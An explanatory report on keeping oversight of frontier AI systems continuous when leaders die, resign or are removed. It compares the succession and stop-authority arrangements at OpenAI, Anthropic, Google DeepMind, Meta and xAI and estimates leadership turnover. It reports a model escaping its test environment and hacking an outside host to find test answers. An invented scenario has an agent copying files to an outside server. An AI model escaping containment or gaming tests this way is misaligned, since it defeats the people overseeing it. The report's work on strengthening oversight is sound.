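# Keeping oversight of powerful AI systems continuous when leaders die, are removed or cannot act

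## What has to pass on when an AI company loses a leader

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their time. In each company, a handful of people can order a shutdown, approve a release, access the accounts and keys that control a model, and decide whether the company keeps its safety promises. Any of them can die, fall ill, resign or lose their job.

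Governments have long prepared for the loss of officials through continuity planning, which settles in advance who takes over, with what powers and from where, so that the most important work goes on. Companies have succession plans, which mostly concern who the next chief executive will be. A company that runs powerful AI systems has a more immediate need for someone whose order to stop a system will take effect at once if the usual person can't give it.

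Oversight authority is the recognised right to decide whether to train, release, restrict or stop an AI system, and the practical means to carry out the decision. It includes stop authority, which is the power to shut a system down or pause it, and release authority, which is the power to deploy a model, restart it or widen access to it.

### The right, the means and the promises

The right to decide rests on law and on a company's own rules: its charter, the votes of its board, and written grants of power to particular posts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before offering shares to the public, describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a separate company that holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s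 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining, so the founders' control can survive the loss of four of them. These rules settle who holds the votes, but they do not pass on the passwords a departed leader held.

The means of carrying out a decision include administrator accounts, cryptographic keys, and staff who recognise the order and act on it. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Feaver (2017) divides a command system into hardware (the technology), software (the rules for using it) and "wetware" (the people), and ranks the people above the rules and the rules above the technology. Knowledge is also one of the means. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*,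 adopt four requirements from earlier research for anyone overseeing an AI system: understanding of the system and of what an intervention would do, the causal power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and fitting intentions. A letter of appointment supplies at most some of the causal power. A successor with a title but no working login is in the position that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where badly designed oversight can leave people with responsibility but no agency to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

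Safety commitments are promises about how the company will build or use AI systems. The company may have made them in a policy, a charter or a contract, or a law may require them. They must pass on along with the leader's powers, because a successor who inherits the power to release a model, but not the promise to test it first, has more power than the predecessor had.

Each of these can pass to a successor without the others. Allen Wu, the chief of Arm China, lost the right to run the company but kept the means. The board of Arm China, the Chinese joint venture of the chip designer Arm, voted in June 2020 to remove him after an investigation found undisclosed conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave and, as TechNode (2022) reported, took control of the company seal, which authorises official documents in China. Holding the seal kept him in effective control for nearly two years. In April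 2022, Arm and the other majority shareholders announced that a unanimous board vote had resolved the matter (Arm, 2022). According to ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed*, Wu was still refusing to leave the following week.

Ben & Jerry's shows how one body can hold a commitment while another holds the right to decide. Fortune (2026) counts three companies that have ever set up guardians of a mission who could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's accuses its parent, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. If the accusation is right, the subsidiary kept its commitment to activism, but the parent had power over the chief executive who had to honour it. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call the equivalent danger for AI companies "Ben & Jerry's Risk".

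The evidence that people can have the means without keeping the promises about their use is more a pattern than a single case. Feaver told the senators that reviews of US nuclear command had found units working around cumbersome procedures in ways their superiors did not properly understand. The units had the equipment but in practice no longer followed the rules on its use. The same could happen at an AI company if an engineer inherits a departed colleague's administrator account along with a script that skips the safety check.

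### An invented company

The worked example from here on is an invented company called Wexcombe. It trains one frontier model, sells access to it, and runs many copies internally as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It has a headquarters and a second site eight time zones away. Six people at the company matter most in this example.

| Post | Usual location | What the post controls at the start |
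|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Headquarters | Holds stop authority and release authority |
| President | Headquarters | Runs staff, money and contracts; has no written power over models |
| Chief scientist | Headquarters | Directs training and knows the model best |
| Head of safety | Second site | Tests models and can recommend a stop, but cannot order one |
| Head of security | Headquarters | Administers the accounts and keys |
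| Independent chair of the board's safety committee | Neither site | Checks that the company keeps its safety commitments; can convene the board |

Wexcombe begins with no written plan for losing its chief executive, head of security or committee chair. The chief executive has the right to stop a system, the head of security has most of the means to do it, and the committee chair holds the promises. On an ordinary day nobody notices this division, because the three can telephone each other.

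### How leaders are lost

The US Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which governs temporary replacements for senior federal officials, covers an officer who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do the job. That wording groups together situations that a company running a dangerous system needs to handle differently.

| Loss | Warning | Can it reverse? | Who may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Often none; sometimes months of known illness | No | The next in line; an attacker, if someone caused the death |
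| Incapacity | None for a stroke, years for a slow decline | Often, sometimes in stages | Aides and deputies who act in the leader's name |
| Unreachable or detained | Usually none | Usually, at an unknown time | A captor; anyone who wants a decision made meanwhile |
| Resignation | Days to months | Rarely, and only by agreement | The successor; a rival that hires the leader |
| Removal | Little for the leader, more for those who plan it | Possible until a successor settles in | Those who voted for it, and the successor |
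| Disputed removal | Often none for staff | Yes, in either direction | Whoever holds the accounts and the staff's loyalty |

Death is the easiest of these to plan for, because it is not in doubt for long and the leader can't contest the handover. Incapacity (a leader alive and in office but unable to exercise its powers) is harder, because somebody has to judge that the leader can't act, and the person best placed to judge may also be the successor.

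A detained leader and one who is merely unreachable can look the same to colleagues, but the two cases need different responses. A chief executive on a long flight is only absent, while one in someone's custody may still have working credentials and a captor who wants to use them. Ditz and colleagues treat this as a failure of what they call self-control, because a threatened overseer's actions really belong to whoever makes the threat. A detained leader's access should therefore be cancelled quickly, which would be inappropriate for a leader who is only travelling.

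Removal is the most awkward case for advance warning, because most of the people who know about it beforehand want it to happen. They can prepare the accounts and the announcement while everyone else learns of it that morning. The removal may also be disputed, as at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days. In such a dispute, staff may receive contradictory orders from two people who each sincerely claim the right to give them.

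### Succession, delegation and devolution

Continuity planners use three words for different ways of passing on powers, though people mix the words up in ordinary speech. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), the US emergency agency's instructions to federal departments, defines all three.

An order of succession is a list, made in advance, of who takes over an office and in what sequence. FEMA requires it to name posts instead of people, so that it doesn't go out of date when someone changes jobs. The successor takes over the whole office, except where the law limits the transfer. If Wexcombe's list puts the president next after the chief executive, followed by the chief scientist, the president becomes acting chief executive when the chief executive dies. An acting chief executive exercises the powers of the office temporarily, without a permanent appointment.

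A delegation of authority is a written grant of particular powers to a named person or post. FEMA wants it to specify when it takes effect and ends, what limits apply and whether the recipient may pass the powers further. Wexcombe's chief executive might keep every release decision but let the head of safety pause any internal agent while the chief executive is travelling. FEMA also uses delegations to give successors their legal powers once an emergency has begun, so delegation and succession overlap in its scheme. For an AI company, it is clearer to use "delegation" only for grants made by an office-holder who remains in place.

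Devolution moves the work itself to another team. FEMA defines it as the transfer of authority and responsibility from the primary operating staff to other staff, and expects the receiving team to be at a distance from the first. Suppose a fire closes Wexcombe's headquarters but injures nobody. The order of succession doesn't apply, because every leader is still in office. The company needs a team at the second site with the logins, training and standing permission to take over monitoring and shutdown.

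A company can just as easily make the reverse mistake and fully equip a second site without deciding who takes charge if the chief executive and the president die in the same car crash.

### Always and never

An emergency power must always work for its rightful holder and never for anyone else. The idea comes from the study of nuclear command. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) cites Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians* for the principle that nuclear weapons should always launch on a proper order and never without one.

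Both demands have serious reasons behind them. If an enemy thinks a first strike could leave a country unable to respond, it has a motive to strike. The country with the fragile command system may also want to fire first, before it loses the ability. Arceneaux cites John Steinbruner's 1978 work on strategic stability, among others, for this point. The other demand matters because one unauthorised detonation could start a war.

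Measures that serve one requirement tend to undermine the other. Pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance to use an emergency power if its normal holder cannot be reached, helps a force respond after an attack on its leaders. But it also increases the number of people who could launch by mistake or on their own initiative. Layers of authorisation reduce that danger, but they slow the response and make it easier to disable the whole system by killing a few people at the top. Subordinates with a job to do also have a stronger incentive to find ways around restrictions as those restrictions get tighter, which Feaver calls the "paradox of control". A measure meant to serve "never" can therefore undermine it. Feaver thinks the balance between the two requirements needs adjusting as technology and threats change, and that no single solution is best.

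Wexcombe could go to either of two extremes. It could make its shutdown command depend on a hardware key that only the chief executive carries. A thief or an angry employee would struggle to misuse the command, but nobody could use it if the chief executive were in intensive care. Or the company could give the command to all forty engineers who take turns on night duty. Somebody would always be awake to use it, but an attacker would have forty people to bribe, threaten or deceive. Ditz and colleagues point out more generally that human oversight creates a new attack surface, so adding overseers also adds risk. Splitting a key so that several people must act together is one attempt at a compromise.

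The nuclear comparison fails in one important respect, because a missile stays in its silo if it receives no order, while an AI agent carries on with its task. If the authority to stop the agent doesn't work for its rightful holder, the agent keeps running, which is what that authority was meant to prevent.

### What happens during a gap

AI systems increasingly act without waiting for a person to approve each step, which makes a gap in oversight matter more. METR, which tests AI models, uses a "time horizon" as a rough indicator of how much they can do alone. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours, up from about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the newer figure ran from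 5.3 to 66 hours, so the exact number deserves little weight, and it is now old. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. People often mistake it for the length of time that the AI runs unattended. An agent may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would, so it could do several days' worth of human work in one night while the company has no leader.

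AI agents have also done harm before anyone responsible knew. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to its test. Anthropic then went through 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar incidents involving six runs, the earliest dating from April. Both companies had their leaders in place throughout, so these failures of detection and containment are not direct evidence about succession. But they show that part of the time available to respond can pass before anyone raises an alarm. Having to search for someone entitled to act would add to that delay.

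Anthropic expects the problem to grow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that autonomous systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention". The company also told them it could lose track of its own operations, because its models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

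Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way to write the problem down. Let C_AI(t) stand for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap between the two is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and gives no threshold for danger. They use it mainly to ask whether control keeps pace as capability grows. When a company loses a leader, by contrast, C_AI stays the same while C_control drops at once, and the drop is larger the more control depended on that person.

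At Wexcombe, nearly all of a leader's authority has to pass on. Suppose the chief executive has a stroke at six on a Friday evening, while agents are working on tasks due 63 hours later, at nine on Monday. On Saturday the head of safety sees an agent copying files to an outside server and calls the chief executive to recommend a stop, but nobody answers. The head of security could cut the agent off in a minute but has no authority to do so, and halting the wrong job would destroy a week of somebody's work. The committee chair can convene the board, but someone has to think to call the chair first.

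## Finding who can stop or release a frontier model today

An outsider trying to find out who can stop or release a company's model has to consult several published documents. The company's safety framework, which sets the tests a model must pass, usually states which post makes the final decision. Its charter, which a prospectus or annual report summarises, sets out who elects the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Agreements with governments can add further powers. Press reports are often the best guide to who currently holds each post.

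The simplest method is to take one power at a time and ask who holds it, who the named alternate is, and what happens if neither can act. At Wexcombe, the chief executive holds the power to stop a model and has no named alternate. If the chief executive cannot act, the decision falls to the board, but someone has to think of convening it.

It helps to list people as well as posts, because one person often holds several posts and a single death can leave them all vacant. It also helps to record who can halt a release separately from who can stop a model that is already running. Most published rules are about releases, and an agent used only inside the company may never go through a release decision.

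### OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and choosing safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, "or a designated alternative" then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

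Unlike Wexcombe, OpenAI has an alternate for its release authority, but the framework does not identify that person by name or post. The obvious guess is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, who took on a wider operating role in 2026. But that role does not give him release authority, and the framework does not make him Altman's deputy for this purpose. It also does not specify whether the designation is permanent or Altman makes a new one each time he is away. That would matter a great deal after a stroke, because a leader who falls ill without warning has no chance to designate anyone.

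At OpenAI, a committee can also halt a release. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. As part of that change, it signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

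The memorandum lets the committee halt releases, but Stokel-Walker does not describe any power to approve them. The power to halt does not depend on the chief executive, so it should survive his loss. If OpenAI lost both Altman and his alternate, new releases would presumably have to wait, but the committee could still block one already under way, which is the right arrangement for a company with a dangerous product.

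The memorandum is less useful for Wexcombe's problem, an agent copying files at the weekend, because the power that Stokel-Walker describes concerns releases and safety procedures. A determined committee could probably treat an order to shut down an internal agent as a change of procedure, but its members would first have to hear about the agent and meet.

If the chief executive and the alternate are both gone, the company's directors can appoint a new chief executive. If the directors are the problem, the foundation can replace them. It owns only 26% of the company, but the memorandum confirms that it can appoint and remove every director. Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 shows that removal does happen in practice.

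Many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this arrangement. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Sharing directors also threatens continuity, because each one who dies or resigns leaves two vacancies, and an accident at a joint meeting could disable both the company's directors and the people meant to replace them.

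OpenAI has reduced the overlap between its foundation and commercial boards a little. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic has published far more about who elects its directors than about who can stop a model. Its October 2026 prospectus was preliminary and subject to change. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended filing had added third-quarter results and new text about AI safety by early November. Zinner (2026) used the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* and found that it kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's board majority, so the basic division of power was still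 in place when the shares began trading in November.

The board has seven seats. The names of their occupants in the table come from *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report that Ya Libnan reprinted in September, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong dated 7 October.

| Seats | Who elects the director once the shares are public | Occupants in early autumn 2026 |
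|---|---|---|
| Three | Shareholders in a general vote, where the founders' single share counts for 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi; Anthropic had yet to name the third director for after the offering |
| Four | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, and one vacancy |

The trust elects and removes its directors through a special share called Class T, which carries no vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can offer advice and choose directors, so a trustee who wanted to stop a model would have to persuade the board to order it, or help replace directors until the board would.

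One of the trust's seats had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. Before the share offering, this left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The vacancy therefore gave him the deciding vote on a board where the trust was supposed to have the majority. He could not have used that vote to block his own dismissal, which would be a plain conflict of interest, but he could have used it on a disputed release. It is unclear from press accounts whether the new charter keeps the tie-break.

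Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats needs a further approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three seats, as many as the founders can.

The trust also had a vacancy when Anthropic filed the final prospectus, with four of its five places filled. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. This works well for replacing one trustee because the others can still vote, but with four trustees, a two-two split could block an appointment.

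If all the trustees were gone, someone would need to know the terms of the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in October. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement that loops suspects could bind the trust's choice of directors. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives its directors time to object.

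### Who releases a model at Anthropic

None of these voting rules specifies who approves a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a decision. He said this even though he admires the structure as an experiment in corporate governance. A board can normally overrule a chief executive, but only if it knows about the decision.

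Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, fills part of the gap. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. It has since revised the policy, so this arrangement may have changed. Requiring two people is reasonably safe for releases, because losing either one delays the release, but it would be a bad rule for stopping an agent, when delay is dangerous.

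The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, lists the committee's members in October as Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The report doesn't describe the committee as having the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has.

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, a director and one of the seven founders who control the special share. His sister Daniela is president, chairs the board, sits on the nominating and governance committee and is also one of the seven. If Anthropic lost both at once, it would have no chief executive, president or board chair. The remaining directors could still meet and appoint a new chief executive. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it has already chosen a successor.

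### What happens as the founders leave

The founders' special share, called Class F, belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus that excludes Ben Mann from the LLC, although he has been at Anthropic since its founding and often appears in public as a co-founder. Anthropic has been inconsistent about his status, calling him a co-founder in an October 2026 announcement but featuring only seven people in its December 2024 video of the co-founders.

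A majority of the members directs how the share votes. While there are seven members, any four can control its vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If a majority can't agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, the ordinary shares that the public can buy.

A little arithmetic shows how much this rule matters. Let *a* be the fraction of Class A votes in favour of a proposal. If the founders agree to support it, the total in favour is

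0.501 + 0.499*a*,

which is more than half even if every Class A holder votes against. If the founders deadlock, their share divides in the same proportion as Class A, and the total becomes

0.501*a* + 0.499*a* = *a*.

The Class A holders then decide the matter by themselves. The founders can still vote their own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. He also equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4%. Those votes would help in a close contest but not control it.

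The table follows the LLC as members leave, assuming that nobody takes their places.

| Members left | Needed to direct the share | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | Nothing yet |
| Six | Four | A three-three tie becomes possible |
| Three | Two | Two people can direct 50.1% of the general vote |
| Two | Two | A 90-day period begins, after which the share lapses |

If the first founder to go is the chief executive, the general vote barely changes, because four members can still agree and the share keeps its full weight. But the company has lost the person most likely to be giving orders about its models. A company can therefore protect its voting structure against the loss of a leader without protecting its operations at all.

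After four departures, the share still carries 50.1% of the vote, but two of the three remaining members can use it to elect three directors and decide most other questions that go to shareholders. An attacker would have to bribe or threaten only two people instead of four.

After the fifth departure, the two remaining members must agree on every vote or let the Class A holders decide. After 90 days with fewer than three members, the share disappears. Class A holders then elect the three directors the founders used to choose, and the trust keeps its four. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers.

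All of this is less certain if members can have successors. Dina reports that the founders may name confidential, ranked successors. The Reuters report in Ya Libnan, based on an early copy of the prospectus, says the share starts to lapse when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain. Lichtenberg, by contrast, writes of fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. If successors count, five founders could die and the LLC could still have seven members, so the 90-day period would never begin. How a founder leaves may also matter. Reuters lists resignation, death, selling too many shares and removal for cause as reasons for leaving the LLC. It seems more natural for a founder who dies to have a successor than for one removed for misconduct, but the press accounts do not specify which departures allow one.

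The confidential list is an order of succession, but a very different one from the lists of posts that FEMA requires. Secrecy protects successors from lobbying and threats, and lets a founder change the ranking without a public quarrel. But it also prevents staff and shareholders from judging in advance whether a successor is suitable. Secrecy would be dangerous in a list of people entitled to shut down a model, because engineers have to recognise a valid order within minutes. It does less harm in a list for shareholder votes, because companies usually announce those votes weeks ahead.

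Reuters does not list incapacity among the ways a member can leave. If the LLC's rules also omit it, a founder in a coma would remain a member and still count towards the number needed for a majority. This would be an inconvenience with seven members, but with three, the other two would have to agree on everything, and if they disagreed, the Class A holders would decide.

### Can the founders overrule the trust?

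Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' support (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also thinks the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

Employees would have a vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic planned to issue to all its staff except the co-founders. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic restricts Class E to votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. If those protections include the trust's own rights, Mowshowitz's first reading makes sense. The founders would cast most of the general vote, the employees would give separate consent, and together they could rewrite the trust's powers.

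The older charter was stricter. As loops reads it, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. He found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust, and he presumed that any such mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement. According to KSL, the new filing provides for the Class T share to cease to exist, and Anthropic says the aim is to preserve "long-term flexibility". Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from various parties. These accounts are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, but that reading depends on the exact votes required, which they don't give.

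"Overrule" also needs some care, because the founders may only be able to alter the trust's powers eventually, and only if the employees go along with it. Changing the charter is a slow way to settle an argument about a release. In the meantime, the founders' share has no say in electing the trust's four directors, who can outvote the other three when all four seats are full. The founders run Anthropic from day to day because they hold its senior jobs, and a board majority could dismiss them from those jobs.

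Mowshowitz's second reading is partly right. When the founders' share lapses, the trust gains no new seats and no vote on general matters, but its influence over the company would grow because it would lose its main rival. Votes that two or three people could once direct would be spread among all the Class A holders, who would find it much harder to combine against the trust.

The trust still would not run Anthropic in the ordinary sense, because trustees are barred from managing the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support his view. Lichtenberg lists Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They may judge chief executives very well, but they would have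 to rely on other people for a technical judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so it has no separate board elections to trace. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Google gave DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and two other internal councils as examples. A council can still meet after losing a member. But these examples do not show which body decides in a particular case, and the framework names nobody who can act if no council can meet.

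Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and give them a little over half of all votes. According to Google's 2004 prospectus, a Class B holder's shares would normally convert into ordinary shares with one vote each when the holder died. But either founder could leave voting control of his shares to the other, who would keep the extra votes for nine months before the shares converted.

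This rule is unusually clear and has a large effect. Suppose each founder starts with 26 of every 100 votes. Nine months after one of them dies, his shares carry only 2.6 votes, and the total has fallen from 100 to 76.6. The survivor's 26 votes are now about 34% of the total, so he remains very powerful but can no longer win every vote by himself. By comparison, Anthropic's share stays at 50.1% until fewer than three founders remain, then lapses all at once.

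Meta's arrangements depend much more on one person. Mark Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive and controls a majority of the votes. Meta has warned investors in its annual reports that if he dies, his shares will go to people or entities he has designated. Meta's high-vote shares generally become ordinary shares when they change hands, with exceptions for some estate planning. Whether one heir inherits control of the company therefore depends on private arrangements that Zuckerberg can make by himself. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 describes risk levels at which the company would stop developing a model but names no alternate for the person who gives the order.

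Outside shareholders can't fill such a gap. Reuters reported, in an article reprinted by Ya Libnan, that Meta resisted shareholder activists on policy issues for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety.

Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX has since sold shares to the public. According to Reuters, the offering concentrated power with Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI proposed assigning "risk owners" to particular dangers and raised the possibility of temporarily shutting down a system in an emergency. It did not name who would order the shutdown, or who would do so if that person could not. Readers can check SpaceX's prospectus for what happens to Musk's votes if he dies.

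Incapacity is a harder case than death for all three companies. A controlling shareholder who has lost capacity still owns the shares, so a rule that converts those shares on death does not apply. Someone with legal authority to act for the shareholder, such as a guardian or the trustee of a family trust, would normally cast the votes. That person could have a decisive say over an AI company without ever having worked in one.

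In the table below, "undisclosed" means that the published policies and the accounts of company filings give no answer.

| Company | Power | Holder | Alternate | If both are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approve a release | Chief executive | A "designated alternative"; name undisclosed | Directors appoint a new chief executive; who acts meanwhile is undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Halt a release | Chief executive, or the Safety and Security Committee | Either can act without the other | The foundation can replace the company's directors |
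| OpenAI | Stop a model running internally | Presumably the chief executive | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Approve a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 policy; no clear final decider in the prospectus | Undisclosed | Directors appoint a new chief executive; who acts meanwhile is undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Stop a model running internally | Presumably the chief executive | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
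| Anthropic | Elect and remove four directors | The trust | The remaining trustees | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Direct 50.1% of general votes | A majority of Founder LLC | Ranked successors; names confidential | Class A holders, after 90 days with fewer than three members |
| Google DeepMind | Approve a release or a response to danger | Internal councils | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alphabet | Control shareholder votes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | The surviving founder, for nine months | Remaining shareholders |
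| Meta | Approve a release or stop a model | Senior leaders under Mark Zuckerberg | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta | Control shareholder votes | Mark Zuckerberg | People or entities he has designated; names undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Approve a release or stop a model | Senior leaders under Elon Musk | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

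## Estimating how often leaders are lost and what a gap costs

A company without a chosen alternate for its chief executive will probably need one within a few years. Large companies replace about one chief executive in nine each year, and a sizeable minority of those changes are dismissals. Researchers have studied companies and countries that lost a leader by chance, but they measured profits, share prices and political change, not the oversight of dangerous systems.

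### How often companies change chief executives

Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), a search firm's report, lists 168 new chief executives in 2025 across 1,507 US companies of all sizes. That is a yearly rate of about 11%, and the count was the highest since 2010. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* gives the same rate for a wider sample, in which 411 of more than 3,600 companies changed chief executive. The Conference Board, a business research group, also put the rate at 11% for the 3,000 largest listed US companies. For the S&P 500 alone, it projected 13% for 2025, up from 10% the year before.

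Turnover may have eased since then. According to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026), 101 chief executives left companies in the world's main share indices in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier.

The figures for technology companies conflict. Spencer Stuart found that new appointments in technology, media and telecommunications rose from 18 to 33 in 2025, a rate of 14%. In Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), technology departures halved in the same year, from 40 to 20. Spencer Stuart tracks US companies, many of them small, and includes media and telecommunications, while Russell Reynolds tracks large companies worldwide. Neither figure is a good guide to a frontier AI company, so 11% is a better starting point, even though it looks less specific.

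Estimates of how many departing leaders are forced out vary more, because US companies have to announce a departure but not explain it. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) puts the share at 39.8% for 2025 and about 33% for all 2,705 departures the firm examined from 2017 onwards. The firm scores each departure out of ten for signs such as short notice, short tenure and a weak share price, and counts those scoring eight or more as forced. *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022) gives a lower share, 27.5% of 3,280 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2010.

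If 11% of chief executives leave each year and between 27.5% and 39.8% of those departures are forced, then companies force out between 3% and 4.4% of their chief executives each year. Egon Zehnder's *When to Trigger a CEO Succession* reports that almost one in three of 236 very large companies lost a chief executive to a disruptive event within a decade, most often misconduct, poor results or illness. A steady rate of about 4% a year would produce that result. Forced departures and disruptive losses only partly overlap, since a board can prepare a dismissal for months and a sudden death is not a dismissal, but 4% a year is a usable rough figure for abrupt losses.

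Death accounts for little of this turnover. A company is much more likely to lose its chief executive to a board decision than to sudden death. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, searched press releases, news reports and company filings for chief executives of listed US companies who died between 1980 and 2012. They found 449, of whom 152 died suddenly. That is about 14 deaths a year among several thousand companies, or well under 1%.

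Many boards have made some preparation. In a 2024 survey by NACD, the US association of company directors, 71% of public-company directors said their board had identified an interim chief executive for an emergency. In an NACD survey of private-company directors, 36% said their board would be unprepared to identify a successor if the chief executive left tomorrow, and another 10% were unsure whether the board had identified one. The percentages can't be compared directly because the questions differ, and both surveys asked directors to assess their own boards. Even a board that has chosen an interim chief executive may not have given that person a login or any written authority over a model.

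### From one post to six

Let *h* be the chance that a post changes hands in a given year. The holder is still there after one year with probability 1 − *h*, and after *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. The chance of at least one change is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

Over five years, this comes to about 47% at 12% a year, or 44% at the measured 11%. For *n* posts with the same rate, the exponent becomes *n* × *t*, if one person's departure doesn't affect anyone else's.

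| Yearly rate | One post, five years | Any of six posts, one year | Any of six posts, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (abrupt losses) | 18% | 22% | 71% |
| 11% (all changes) | 44% | 50% | 97% |
| 14% (technology, media and telecoms) | 53% | 60% | 99% |

At Wexcombe, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the six important posts changes hands in any given year. Over five years, a change is almost certain, and the chance of at least one abrupt loss is better than two-thirds.

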